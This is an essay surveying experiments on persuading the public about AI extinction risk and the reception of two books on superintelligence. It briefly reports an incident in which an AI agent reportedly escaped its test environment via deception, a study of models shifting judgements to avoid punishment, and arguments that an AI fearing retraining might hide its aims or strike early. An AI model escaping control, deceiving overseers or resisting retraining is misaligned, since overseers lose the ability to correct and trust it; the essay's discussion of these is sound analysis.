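### Two early experiments

The oldest and largest of the six is Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016). Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog to read an essay and say how concerned they were about AI, and more than 3,600 took part. The last digit of their birth date determined which of five essays they got. Four argued that AI is dangerous, including one by Alexander himself. The fifth, by the physicist Sean Carroll, was about whether we live in a simulation. It served as a placebo, to show how people would answer after reading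 a long essay unrelated to AI risk. Alexander removed the authors' names, and about two thirds of readers had no idea who had written their essay.

Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* puts the average rise in concern at half a point on a scale from 1 to 10. The differences between the four AI essays could have been due to chance, but the gap between them and the placebo could not. It was a small gap, since all five groups ended with averages between 5 and 6. Alexander also asked about separate steps of the argument:

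| How likely, from 1 to 10 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People will invent human-level AI before 2100. | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Human-level AI will become superintelligent within 30 years. | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Human-level AI will become superintelligent within one year. | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| A superintelligent AI would turn hostile to humanity. | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| A hostile superintelligence would defeat humans. | 6.8 | 7.1 |

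Readers had the most doubts about speed. Alexander had expected more opposition to the claims that AI will eventually become superintelligent and that humans would lose a war against it.

A month later he asked them again. Concern had fallen by about 0.2 points, which he estimated left about two thirds of the effect. But only 2,347 of the original 3,627 people answered. If those who were unmoved by their essay were less likely to come back, the lasting effect was smaller than he estimated.

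One reader suspected that people were being polite. They could tell that an essay was trying to convince them, and might have given its author the benefit of the doubt without changing their minds. Alexander replied that some people in the placebo group had asked what their essay had to do with AI risk, so they hadn't spotted the placebo. He had also let half the sample skip the first set of questions, and their final answers were much the same as everyone else's. This addresses the concern that people remembered their first answer and raised it to please him, but those who skipped the first questions could still have been polite. The same reader wondered whether the result would hold up if someone "less beloved" ran the experiment. Alexander's readers were also unusually familiar with the debate, and only about 2% had never heard of it.

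In 2023, Alexia Georgiadis ran ten online surveys at the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that wants the public to know about existential risks, to test how news articles and videos affected people's views. Each survey had 50 American or Dutch participants. Before and after reading an article or watching a video, they estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it by 4.8 points more than articles did. Participants also listed the events they thought most likely to cause extinction. Afterwards, 40% added AI to their list or moved it up, with the share ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the article or video.

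This change is much larger than the one Alexander found, but the study design is weaker. It had no placebo, and participants answered the same question twice within a few minutes, with a frightening video in between, so they could easily have guessed what the researcher hoped to hear. Georgiadis also did not check how long the change lasted.

A reader of the summary criticized the study for counting a higher estimate as raised awareness but a lower one as no change. If 30 of 100 people raised their estimates at random and another 30 lowered theirs, this method would still count 30 people as made more aware by the video. The averages don't have this problem, so they are the better result to quote. Another reader warned that people who take surveys on Prolific, the platform Georgiadis used, are more liberal and better educated than most Americans. This reader said that 74% of them had voted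 for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

### An argument about music

Katja Grace and Nathan Young used much shorter texts and got much smaller changes. They wrote up ten arguments for the research group AI Impacts, each concluding that AI is an existential risk, and tried them on the American public out of curiosity. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (Grace and Young, 2024) describes four polls with about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the main one. They call the work a "small and scrappy poll" and did not check it carefully for errors.

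Each person first estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause human extinction or a substantial loss of human power. The average estimate was 24% and the median was 11%. The person then read one argument, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

The arguments were a few lines long. In the version AI Impacts published, one generalizes the comparison with gorillas to the claim that AI will dominate humans as humans dominate other animals. Counterarguments followed, including that elephants are far more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them.

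In the first poll, people saw the counterarguments too. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their probability, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. Many of those who lowered it said they had found the argument fairly compelling. This confused Grace and Young, who removed the counterarguments from later rounds. In the main poll that followed, 20% of people raised their probability, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

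A rise that small could be due to chance. If everyone who changed their answer had tossed a coin to decide the direction, a split at least as uneven as the main poll's (roughly 100 people to 75) would turn up about one time in 14. A split at least as uneven as 21 to 7 would turn up about one time in 80. So these polls are better evidence that people came down after reading both sides than that they went up after reading one. Grace is unlikely to have hoped for this result, since she had published an essay called *Let's think about slowing down AI* on the AI Impacts blog in 2022.

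Grace and Young did not assign the counterarguments at random within one poll, so other differences between the rounds may have contributed to the result. People who lower their estimates after reading both sides aren't necessarily being irrational, because someone who starts at 24% may have assumed that the case for catastrophe was stronger than the few lines on the screen. The order may also matter, because the counterarguments came last and nobody answered them. A commenter suggested following each one with a reply, which would show whether people respond to the substance of an objection or just to its existence.

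The most awkward result came from a sham argument. Grace and Young introduced it like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Of the eleven texts, it was the third most compelling and the third worst at raising people's probability estimates. Grace and Young see this as evidence against the idea that real arguments persuade people better than random noise does and that the public can tell the difference.

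That may be slightly too gloomy. It is quite believable that AI will help to make a lot of music, and some people may have rated whether they agreed with the text rather than whether it showed a threat to humanity. Others may give a middling rating to anything a researcher shows them. All eleven averages fell between 2 and 3, so an argument could rank third without scoring much higher than the rest. Whichever explanation is right, a campaigner learns very little from hearing that the public finds an argument "fairly compelling".

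The arguments were a little easier to tell apart by how much they changed people's probabilities than by how people rated them. The texts that Grace and Young thought weakest, including the sham, were roughly the worst at raising estimates. The three best were about familiar human failings: people with much more power might make choices that others would consider catastrophic, AI could spread dangerous technologies, and events could move too fast for anyone to control. Arguments about AI systems with their own bad goals, which the popular books emphasize, ranked lower. But only about 45 people read each text, so small differences in rank mean little.

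Citing expert opinion did worst, even though people who worry about AI often do it. A commenter on the poll suggested that this was because the text gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts put on human extinction. Anyone who had started at the median of 11% could reasonably lower their estimate after reading that. In the Existential Risk Observatory's study, by contrast, one of the most effective items was a CNN video featuring Stephen Hawking. Hawking's fame may have helped, although another reader credited a fluent speaker in the same video, the writer James Barrat. An alarmed expert may therefore raise people's estimates while a survey of experts may lower them, but nobody has compared the two directly.

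The way people entered their answers also affected how much their views seemed to change. Those who used a slider changed their answers more often, both up and down, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice without remembering the number. Those who used buttons gave much lower probabilities from the start. According to Young, the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers look acceptable. Buttons can also hide real changes. One covered 5% to 25%, so a move from 6% to 24% would not have shown up.

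### An hour at Harvard

A live event gives people far more of the argument than a few lines on a screen. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Their paper, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event. About 180 people attended, so the comparison leaves out about half the audience.

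The median answer went from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. People chose from seven ranges, so even a small change in their answers could move the median by a whole range. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

The less people had heard about the subject before, the more they moved:

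| Heard or read before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

All four groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't simply catching up with everyone else. The main reason for the pattern is probably that people who already knew the argument had less to learn from hearing it again. The fall among self-described experts comes from only two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have learned more from the objections. One objection was that language models learn from human writing and so may be better able to interpret human goals.

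Newcomers' confidence in their own estimates also rose, by 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares note that people whose estimates rose also tended to become surer, and regard this as a sign that they had really updated their beliefs. But hearing a good speaker on an unfamiliar subject would probably have the same effect. Alexander, for example, was sure of Velikovsky's ancient history until he read the rebuttals. An hour's introduction to a long dispute could reasonably have left newcomers with a higher estimate and less confidence in it.

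A split of 29 to 6 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the study had no control group, such as an audience that heard a sceptic or a talk on another subject. People who have just heard a speaker argue that everyone will die may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. They also reported their prior knowledge only after the event, when some may have realized how little they had known. The speaker was one of the study's two authors, had written the book under discussion, and runs an institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits and warn that one event with one speaker may not be typical.

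The objections at Harvard did not lower people's estimates the way the counterarguments had in Grace and Young's first poll. Kestin put the objections to Soares, who could answer them, while readers of the poll saw no reply to the point about elephants and beetles. If that explains the difference, people's estimates depend a good deal on which side speaks last.

### Which warning would make people act

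Raising people's probability estimates is of limited use to campaigners if nobody acts on them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) therefore asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to involve the public in AI policy. They take the risk of extinction seriously and want the public to demand regulation, but they recommend messages about other subjects.

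The study used 18 messages, three for each of six themes. Every participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Jobs ranked first, children second and weapons of mass destruction third. Inequality and mental health ranked lower, and extinction came last. Extinction ranked last or second-last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth.

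This method is good at ranking messages, because people can't call all of them important. For the same reason, it can't show how well any of them works. One theme has to come last even if all 18 messages would persuade people to contact their representatives, or if none would. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. A single message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, sharply lowered the average for mental health. Without it, the theme would have scored zero, meaning people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. A better message about extinction might have changed that theme's rank too.

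Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the failure of extinction messages. They admit that applying these explanations to AI is "inferential", because they have no experiment that tests this. Their own results and the other studies provide some rough tests.

**Avoiding thoughts of death.** According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defensive, so they cling to what they already believe and dismiss the reminder. This does happen to some people. One of Alexander's readers had a school friend who became a climate sceptic because climate change was too terrifying to think about, and Gowers admitted to something similar about AI. But if thoughts of death put people off, messages about weapons of mass destruction should also have failed, and they did better than messages about extinction. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people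 who talked about children kept bringing up two teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, who had died by suicide in cases the press connected with chatbots. Those deaths seem to have held people's attention. The theory is mainly about a person's own death, so interest in the teenagers' deaths doesn't refute it, but the result for weapons is harder to reconcile with it. The theory also doesn't predict that people will raise their estimates after a warning about extinction, as they did at Harvard and in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys.

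**Underestimating exponential growth.** People tend to expect steady growth from things that in fact keep doubling. Trippenbach and colleagues think this makes scenarios such as "AI 2027" feel unrealistic. Alexander's table partly fits this explanation, because his readers had the most trouble believing that AI could go from human level to superintelligence in a year. But even readers who understood exponential growth should have rated that lower than the same change within 30 years, since anything that happens within one year also happens within 30. The explanation also fits long scenarios better than single sentences. A message that AI might kill everyone need not mention growth, and it can frighten a reader who has never heard of exponential growth.

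People remember information better when they relate it to themselves, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that most people can picture losing a job or a child, while nothing in their lives resembles an AI takeover. This explanation fits how the themes ranked, but not which people responded most strongly. Older people responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children, especially those over 65 with adult children, yet many people of that age have no job to lose. People without children still ranked the messages about children second, presumably out of concern for others, and that concern ought to make a message about extinction more effective too.

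The self-reference effect is also a finding about memory, and remembering a message doesn't necessarily make people act on it. An experiment on another distant danger, climate change, gives some reason for doubt. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) had AI write personalized letters to American parents as though from the future. It reports that the parents felt more empathic concern but no closer personal connection to the problem, and concludes that such appeals have clear limits. Letters that sounded artificial may have put some parents off, so a human writer might have done better.

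A simpler explanation is that people have different priorities. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* looked at the 26% of people who disagreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their most common reason, which 36% of them mentioned, was that other things mattered more, particularly climate change. These people may have understood the warning and considered it without avoiding it, but still ranked other problems higher. A survey that makes people choose between themes will record that ranking. Others may think that extinction is not going to happen, and a set of focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggests that this belief matters a lot.

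### The Hugging Face incident as evidence

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarizes the results of groups that the research firm Engagious ran with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The groups met in two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script about the risks of AI. The script began with problems people already had, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to catastrophes and ended with proposals for regulation.

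In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that make the technology, as the reason to take catastrophe seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. Starting with everyday concerns, as Trippenbach and colleagues recommend, was not enough to make the later part believable.

For the August round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a plain account of the July break-in at Hugging Face. The new script described how the AI escaped from its test environment and used deception.

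Most participants had never heard of this, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says people stopped dismissing future dangers as scaremongering. One would expect this if disbelief had been the main obstacle. Listeners only have to believe that an incident happened, whereas to accept an executive's warning they have to trust the executive, which a conservative who distrusts Silicon Valley has little reason to do.

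The evidence is weaker than the description suggests. Engagious doesn't report dial scores, the number of participants or the name of a client. It presents its findings as a "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails", so it was clearly looking for persuasive wording. It also changed more than one thing between the rounds. The August script admitted that the dangers sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing. Any of these changes could have helped. To isolate the effect of the incident, Engagious would have had to randomly assign people to two scripts that differed only in whether they mentioned it.

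The incident made people think of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, as well as computer security. Engagious thinks the script may have prompted this by mentioning Hollywood. The reaction also illustrates availability, since a real event had made people more willing to take seriously something they could already picture.

Specialists argued for months about how to describe the OpenAI Hugging Face hack. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, reported that researchers considered the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a very popular account in plain English, in which "secret AI civilizations" rose and fell inside OpenAI. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, sided with the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things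 but objected to Patel's language. A focus group that heard Patel's version would probably have been more alarmed than one that heard Constantin's.

Other critics thought the incident had led people to the wrong conclusion. Higgins (2026) complains in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that commentators treated it as proof against the sceptics before the facts were known. He says OpenAI had not restricted the agents properly and they took a logical route to an outside server. Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times* describes the incident as a chain of poor human decisions, not the escape of a rogue AI.

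These are fair objections to telling the story as a machine uprising, but the incident is still relevant to the argument about superintelligence, which includes the claim that companies in a race will cut corners on safety. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had told executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its new models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible. If the critics are right, the incident supports the claim about companies more strongly than any claim about the agents' goals. A lay audience that hears only about the escape may be persuaded by the weaker part of the evidence.

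### Understanding, agreeing, changing a number and acting

These six studies measured several things that don't always go together, so their results aren't six measurements of a single thing called persuasion.

| What might change | Who measured it, and how |
|---|---|
| Understanding the argument | Grace and Young asked people whether they understood it, but did not test them. |
| Finding it compelling | Grace and Young asked for a rating from 1 to 5. Engagious used dials. |
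| Changing a number | The Existential Risk Observatory and Grace and Young asked for a probability. Kestin and Soares offered ranges. Alexander asked for ratings of likelihood and concern. |
| Being moved to act | Trippenbach and colleagues asked which message would make people likeliest to act. None of the six counted what people actually did. |

Nobody checked whether people understood what they read, which is a serious gap. Asking them may not be enough, since the acquaintances who took Bostrom's fable of the sparrows for a story about the futility of controlling nature might well have said they understood it. It would help to ask a few questions about each text, such as whether the argument requires an AI to hate people. Researchers could then see whether those who understood the argument changed their views more than those who didn't. If both groups changed their views by the same amount,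 the text probably persuaded people through its tone or its author's reputation.

People can find an argument compelling and still become less worried. One of Grace and Young's participants rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered the probability of catastrophe from 26% to 0%. The participant commented that most people expect AI to turn out well, which does little to explain this. Some people probably rate how well an argument is made, then give a probability based on what they believe. Others may be answering more or less at random.

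How researchers ask about a change affects how large it looks. *Effective AI Outreach*, an advocate's small pilot, gave people about three minutes of material and then asked whether they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 79% said yes. Grace and Young's main poll compared people's answers before and after, and only 20% raised their probability. The material and the participants were different, but it is also easy to say yes out of politeness. Politeness is less likely to affect a comparison of two answers, particularly if they are given weeks apart, and of the six only Alexander waited that long.

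People who think an AI catastrophe is likely aren't always concerned about it either. In Alexander's data, a reader found four people who gave the highest possible rating to human-level AI arriving within a century, to its turning hostile and to its defeating humanity, but rated their own concern at 1 or 2 out of 10. They may have been fatalists. They may also have trusted other people to solve the problem, because one of the questions told them to assume that nobody made a special effort to prevent it. With only four such people out of thousands, they could also have been joking. But the same gap appears on a large scale in a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). In that poll, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and more than nine in ten of them, or 25% of the whole sample,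 left AI out of their two most important issues.

People can also support action without believing in the catastrophe. In the July focus groups, participants backed all six policies Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The policies included government tests of AI systems, a duty to report incidents and a switch to turn off an AI in a crisis. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general but accepted the specific measures. One woman in the liberal groups asked who would regulate the regulators.

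## How reviewers and general readers received the books

People more often first meet the argument about superintelligence by hearing that someone famous recommends a book, or by reading a review and deciding from it what to think, than by taking part in an experiment. *Superintelligence* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* both became bestsellers and attracted many reviews, though the first was difficult and hedged its claims, while the second was written to be easy to read and to sound certain.

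### *Superintelligence* and its famous readers

Bostrom's book came out in Britain in July 2014 and ranked 17th on the *New York Times* list of bestselling science books for August. That month Elon Musk made headlines by recommending it and calling AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In March 2015 Bill Gates told an interviewer that he would "highly recommend" it. Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI at the end of 2015, called it the best thing he had ever read on the risks of AI.

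Newspaper reviewers seem to have respected Bostrom's *Superintelligence* more than they enjoyed it. The *Financial Times* found some of the language "opaque" but was convinced that people should start working on the problem. Tom Chivers, in the *Telegraph*, called it a hard but rewarding read. *The Economist* thought that much of the book was necessarily speculative, but that the arrival of a second intelligent species deserved hard thinking even if it seemed remote. *The Guardian*'s reviewer pointed out that the best machines of the day were intelligent in only a limited sense, which was a fair reason for doubt in 2014 but is a much weaker one now.

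The philosopher John Searle was one of two scholars who attacked Bostrom's argument itself. In the *New York Review of Books*, he objected that computers only manipulate symbols and have no beliefs or desires, so they can't want to kill anyone. This objection is still popular. A reader commenting on a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Euan Lawson, who edits the *British Journal of General Practice*, used Searle's Chinese room thought experiment to dismiss the book. But a chess program can beat a grandmaster without wanting anything, and Bostrom's argument is about what a system does, whether or not it has experiences.

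Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, doubted that intelligence is a single quantity that can grow without limit, or that enough of it would let a machine outwit eight billion people. He also thought Bostrom had exaggerated how hard it is to give a machine ethics. Davis suggested naming some admirable people who are now dead, so that the AI can't manipulate their opinions, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. A superintelligence could probably work out what they would have thought, but Bostrom worries that training might not make it care about their views.

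Nobody has measured how many people knew the book only from endorsements and summaries. A bestseller list doesn't show how many buyers finished the book, and Musk's comparison with nuclear weapons reached people who never bought it. The comparison gives a conclusion without the argument for it, so someone who had heard only that could be alarmed but couldn't say which part of the argument they accepted. In his *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares, Scott Alexander guesses that even people who think they know the case for AI danger have heard only "a few stray sentences", just as everyone knows about the *Odyssey* but hardly anyone has read a line of it.

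One lay reader's history fits this guess. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, posted in January 2026 by a Spaniard in their forties, mentions that the reviewer had read Chivers's own book about people who worry about AI and some chapters of *The Precipice*, and planned to read *Superintelligence* later that year. More than a decade after Bostrom published the argument, this reader had met it in several places without having read his version.

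### A bestseller with mixed reviews

Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out on 16 September 2025. By 5 October it was on the *New York Times* bestseller lists for hardcover nonfiction and for combined print and e-books. Its endorsements were aimed at general readers. Penguin quotes the actor and writer Stephen Fry, who praised its use of analogy and parable, and the blogger Tim Urban thought it might prove to be "the most important book of our time". It averages 4.7 from 78 ratings on Apple Books, but people who choose to buy and rate a book with this title are not a random sample of readers.

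Press reviewers were divided. *The Guardian*'s reviewer found the book clear but its conclusions hard to accept, and the paper later named it one of the best books of the year. Tom Whipple, in *The Times*, thought its claims credible and hoped they were wrong. In *The New York Times*, Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual. Adam Becker, in *The Atlantic*, called it "tendentious and rambling", and *New Scientist*'s review called it extremely readable but fatally flawed. Vox's reviewer compared switching between the book's view and the view that AI is a normal technology to looking at the drawing that can be seen as either a rabbit or a duck. *The Spectator* published one writer who called the book important and, a few weeks later, another who said that reading it had at times made him welcome the end of the world.

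A reader who saw one or two of these reviews could have formed almost any impression of the books, and the reviews also spread second hand. Religion News Service reported Becker's argument that people who predict doom "serve the same interests" as people who promise that superintelligence will solve everything. In *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, Karpf says that Becker "did try to warn me" off the book, so Karpf was unlikely to come to it with an open mind. He read it anyway and posted about his irritation as he went.

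### What the reviewers were judging

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says that when a book claims we are all about to die, the only question that matters is whether the claim is correct. Many reviewers devoted much of their reviews to other questions, so we can learn little about the claim by counting good and bad reviews.

Those who did judge the argument mostly found gaps in it. Reason called it a "daisy chain of thought experiments", although in 2014 the magazine had said Bostrom made a strong case that controlling AI was the essential task of the age. Transformer's *Book Review* thought the authors explained fairly well why an AI's goals would differ from ours, but not why that would mean extermination, since people are more intelligent than monkeys and monkeys still exist. A commenter replied that human activity has endangered more than half of primate species.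 That is a good answer to anyone reassured by the comparison, but it doesn't explain why the outcome would be extinction rather than serious harm.

*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* (October 2025), one of the most careful reviews, was written by someone with a background in social science and national security. It questions the claim that an AI would want ever more matter and energy if even one of its many goals could never be fully satisfied. The reviewer is far more intelligent than the mosquitoes in the back yard and dislikes them, but leaves them alive because the pesticides that would kill them would also kill the butterflies and fireflies. An AI with several goals might likewise hold back because pursuing one would damage another. The reviewer admits that a superintelligence could probably invent a spray that kills only mosquitoes. The example therefore shows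 that a powerful agent needn't maximize one thing, but the mosquitoes survive only because the reviewer lacks such a spray, and humans couldn't count on a superintelligence having the same limitation.

The same reviewer found the analogies fun to read but hard to use. Yudkowsky and Soares's evolution analogy includes sweeteners, which satisfy the evolved taste for sugar without supplying any energy. The reviewer replied that in rich countries sugar makes people obese and less fertile, so a sweetener arguably brings them closer to what evolution "wanted". Yudkowsky and Soares would say this misses the point, and the reviewer agrees, but complains that analogies "don't tell me where to stop". James Ball, in The Spectator, noticed that the parables repeatedly show a sceptic scoffing at the wiser, more alarmed character and then dying horribly. Readers of such a story learn whom to side with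 before they have heard a reason.

Other reviewers judged Yudkowsky himself, which doesn't show whether a superintelligence would kill anyone. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, emphasizes his two decades of blogging and fan fiction and concludes that the book is not serious. Alexander takes the same fan fiction, a long retelling of Harry Potter, as evidence of Yudkowsky's talent, because students at MIT have told him privately that it is why they went into AI safety. Transformer's review emphasizes Yudkowsky's part in starting the race he now wants to stop, including introducing DeepMind's founders to their first major backer.

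The proposed policy had few defenders, even among people who share the worry. It would require an international authority to monitor any collection of more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024, and governments to be ready to bomb data centres that break the rules. Ball thought this could start a nuclear war. McLauchlan, in *Book of the Day*, doubted that governments would agree to a moratorium when so much money was at stake. The social scientist, who knows much more about this subject than about AI, was scathing. The book doesn't mention the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for a UN commission to supervise all nuclear projects, after which the United States would destroy its bombs. The plan failed in circumstances that the reviewer considers far more favourable than today's.

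Alexander and the reviewer for Transformer were kinder. Both pointed out that force also backs ordinary arms control, and that the book had put this in the most alarming way. Alexander was more interested in how anyone would persuade the major powers to agree, which the book treats only briefly, than in how inspectors would count chips. These are good reasons to doubt the plan but not the danger, since a problem can be real without having a workable solution. Still, a review that ends with a strong case against the treaty can easily give readers the impression that it has refuted the whole book.

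Reactions to the books' tone were the least predictable. Transformer's reviewer found the writing "unbearably smug", while Ian Leslie in *The Observer* found a book about human extinction "a lot of fun" and was still unconvinced. The reviewer for Changing Lanes reposted *Book Review* with an update after seeing an experiment in which AI models made a series of judgements. About 74% of their judgements were positive, but this fell to 3% when the models were told that positive judgements would bring punishment, although the work they were judging was identical. The reviewer now took more seriously the idea that such systems steer by consequences, which is at least a step towards having goals, but wrote of the prose that "my judgment stands."

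### Reviewing a book one can't check

Several reviewers said that part of the subject was beyond them. The social scientist was persuaded that nobody knows where the threshold of superintelligence lies, but added, "I don't really have the technical competence to be sure". The Spanish reader declined, as "a lay reader", to say which arguments were accurate. Steven Levy, who has covered technology for decades, wrote in *Wired* that he instinctively felt the scenarios were "too bizarre to be true" but couldn't be sure they were wrong. Occam's Typewriter's *Who's Afraid of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a blog review, relied on the authors as "two experts", and so had to decide how far to believe them.

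| Reviewer | What they relied on | Where they ended up |
|---|---|---|
| The social scientist | The authors seem sincere, and their plan would cost technology companies money. | More worried, but not convinced |
| The Spanish reader | Experts, who disagree | A risk of about 1 in 5 |
| Lawson | Hinton and the others who signed the 2023 statement on extinction | Persuaded |
| Occam's Typewriter | The authors' expertise, set against earlier predictions of doom that failed | Largely persuaded, with doubts |

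Before reading the book, the social scientist had suspected that AI executives talked about extinction to promote their products, so it was sensible to check for sincerity. People who want to shut the industry down are unlikely to be advertising it. This removes a reason to distrust them, but they could still be wrong.

Lawson's evidence has a different weakness. He argues that the authors are "not just a couple of cranks" and cites Hinton's estimate of 10–20%. That estimate is a good reason to take the subject seriously, but it is rather weak support for this book, because its authors think the chance is far higher if anyone builds superintelligence. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* opens with similar warnings from Sam Altman and Dario Amodei but reaches the opposite verdict on the book.

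The Spanish reader was less impressed by Yudkowsky and Soares's credentials than Occam's Typewriter was, because they don't build or test modern AI systems. The reader also noticed that the book cites famous scientists when they agree with it and compares the field to alchemy when they don't. A commenter who had worked in machine learning replied that top engineers know how to train a model efficiently, but that this teaches them little about controlling a superintelligence, much as someone who built vats for growing a giant brain would mainly know about vats. The best judges would be people who had done the engineering and also thought hard about the danger. That seems right, but such people disagree with one another too.

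The reader doesn't explain how they arrived at 1 in 5. Someone who gives the authors a one-in-five chance of being right that extinction is 95% likely, and otherwise believes experts who put it at 2%, would get

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 2% = 20.6%.

Readers who defer to experts who disagree can arrive at a high probability even if they think the most alarmed experts are probably wrong. One reader finished the book "not persuaded", but added that a risk of 1 in 5 would be absurdly high and would justify strong countermeasures. This reader would have answered "no" to a survey question about whether the book had convinced them.

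Alexander has a theory about why so many people dismiss the argument without considering it further. He thinks that when a claim would change everything but isn't obviously true, people find it inconvenient, conclude that it must be false, and look for a reason afterwards. He admits to treating warnings about falling sperm counts and dying insects the same way. He thinks the habit has often served people well, since a drastic worldwide response to the overpopulation scare would have been a disaster, but in early 2020 it left them unprepared for Covid. On this view, a book for the public should spend less time on how AI training works and more on why readers shouldn't dismiss this warning along with all the others. The theory is hard to test and a little too convenient for someone who believes the warning. Alexander recognizes this, and imagines a sceptic replying that Alexander took up AI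 in his twenties because everyone that age needs a crusade.

### Whether simplifying the book lost the argument

Collier's *More Was Possible* (September 2025) makes the strongest case that it did. Collier edits *Asterisk*, a magazine close to the AI safety world, and takes the danger seriously, but found the book "significantly less coherent" than the authors' earlier writing. The main example is *fast takeoff*, the idea that AI will jump quickly from below human ability to far above it on most intellectual tasks. The book says humanity will get only one try at aligning a superintelligence. But if AI improves gradually, developers can practise on systems that are nearly as capable and learn from their mistakes. The claim about one try therefore seems to depend on a fast takeoff, which Collier says the book covers in two sentences in the introduction.

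Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the review that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. The social scientist who wrote the review considered the defence that a dangerous AI could realize it was still too weak, behave well and wait. The reviewer wasn't satisfied, because an AI that might or might not win a fight with humanity would be somewhere around human intelligence, and people that clever often attack too early. If the AI also feared that its makers would retrain it, it would have a reason to strike while its chances were poor. Humanity would then get a warning, although the reviewer accepts that companies might apply a quick fix and carry on.

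Collier declined to guess whether newcomers would find the book convincing. The social scientist, who had thought little about AI risk, noticed much the same gap and said the whole claim rests on assuming the missing stage between a harmless AI and an unbeatable one. Ball complained that the book "skips over the route" to such an AI. Alexander saw the same problem in the story of Sable, which becomes dangerous through an invented technique that makes it much cleverer when it runs on more chips. He thought this rigged the story in the authors' favour. The social scientist had read Alexander's review first, so these complaints aren't fully independent, but they suggest that lay readers also noticed the missing explanation. The book could have included it and stayed simple, because anyone can understand the question of whether AI will improve gradually or in a jump.

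Collier's second complaint is about how little the case has changed. In 2006 Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an AI's code by hand, and concluded that its values would go wrong as it rapidly improved itself. The book says that engineers grow AI instead of crafting it, and concludes that its values will go wrong for that reason. Collier asks why the book needs a chapter on how today's systems are made if the old argument still holds. The authors could reasonably answer that two routes to the same danger make it more likely, but the book would then have to set out both. The philosopher William MacAskill, who also worries about AI taking over, was similarly disappointed. He had hoped that the authors would engage with newer research and with criticism of their older arguments.

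Collier advises newcomers to read Yudkowsky's old blog posts, but few will. The Spanish reader estimates that the main collection has 1.2 to 1.4 million words, which would take nearly 90 hours to read at 250 words a minute, and the thoughts on AI are scattered through it. This reader had wanted one clear version of the argument and mostly got it from the book. They thought critics of the parables had forgotten whom the book was for, since each chapter has a code that links to longer answers online.

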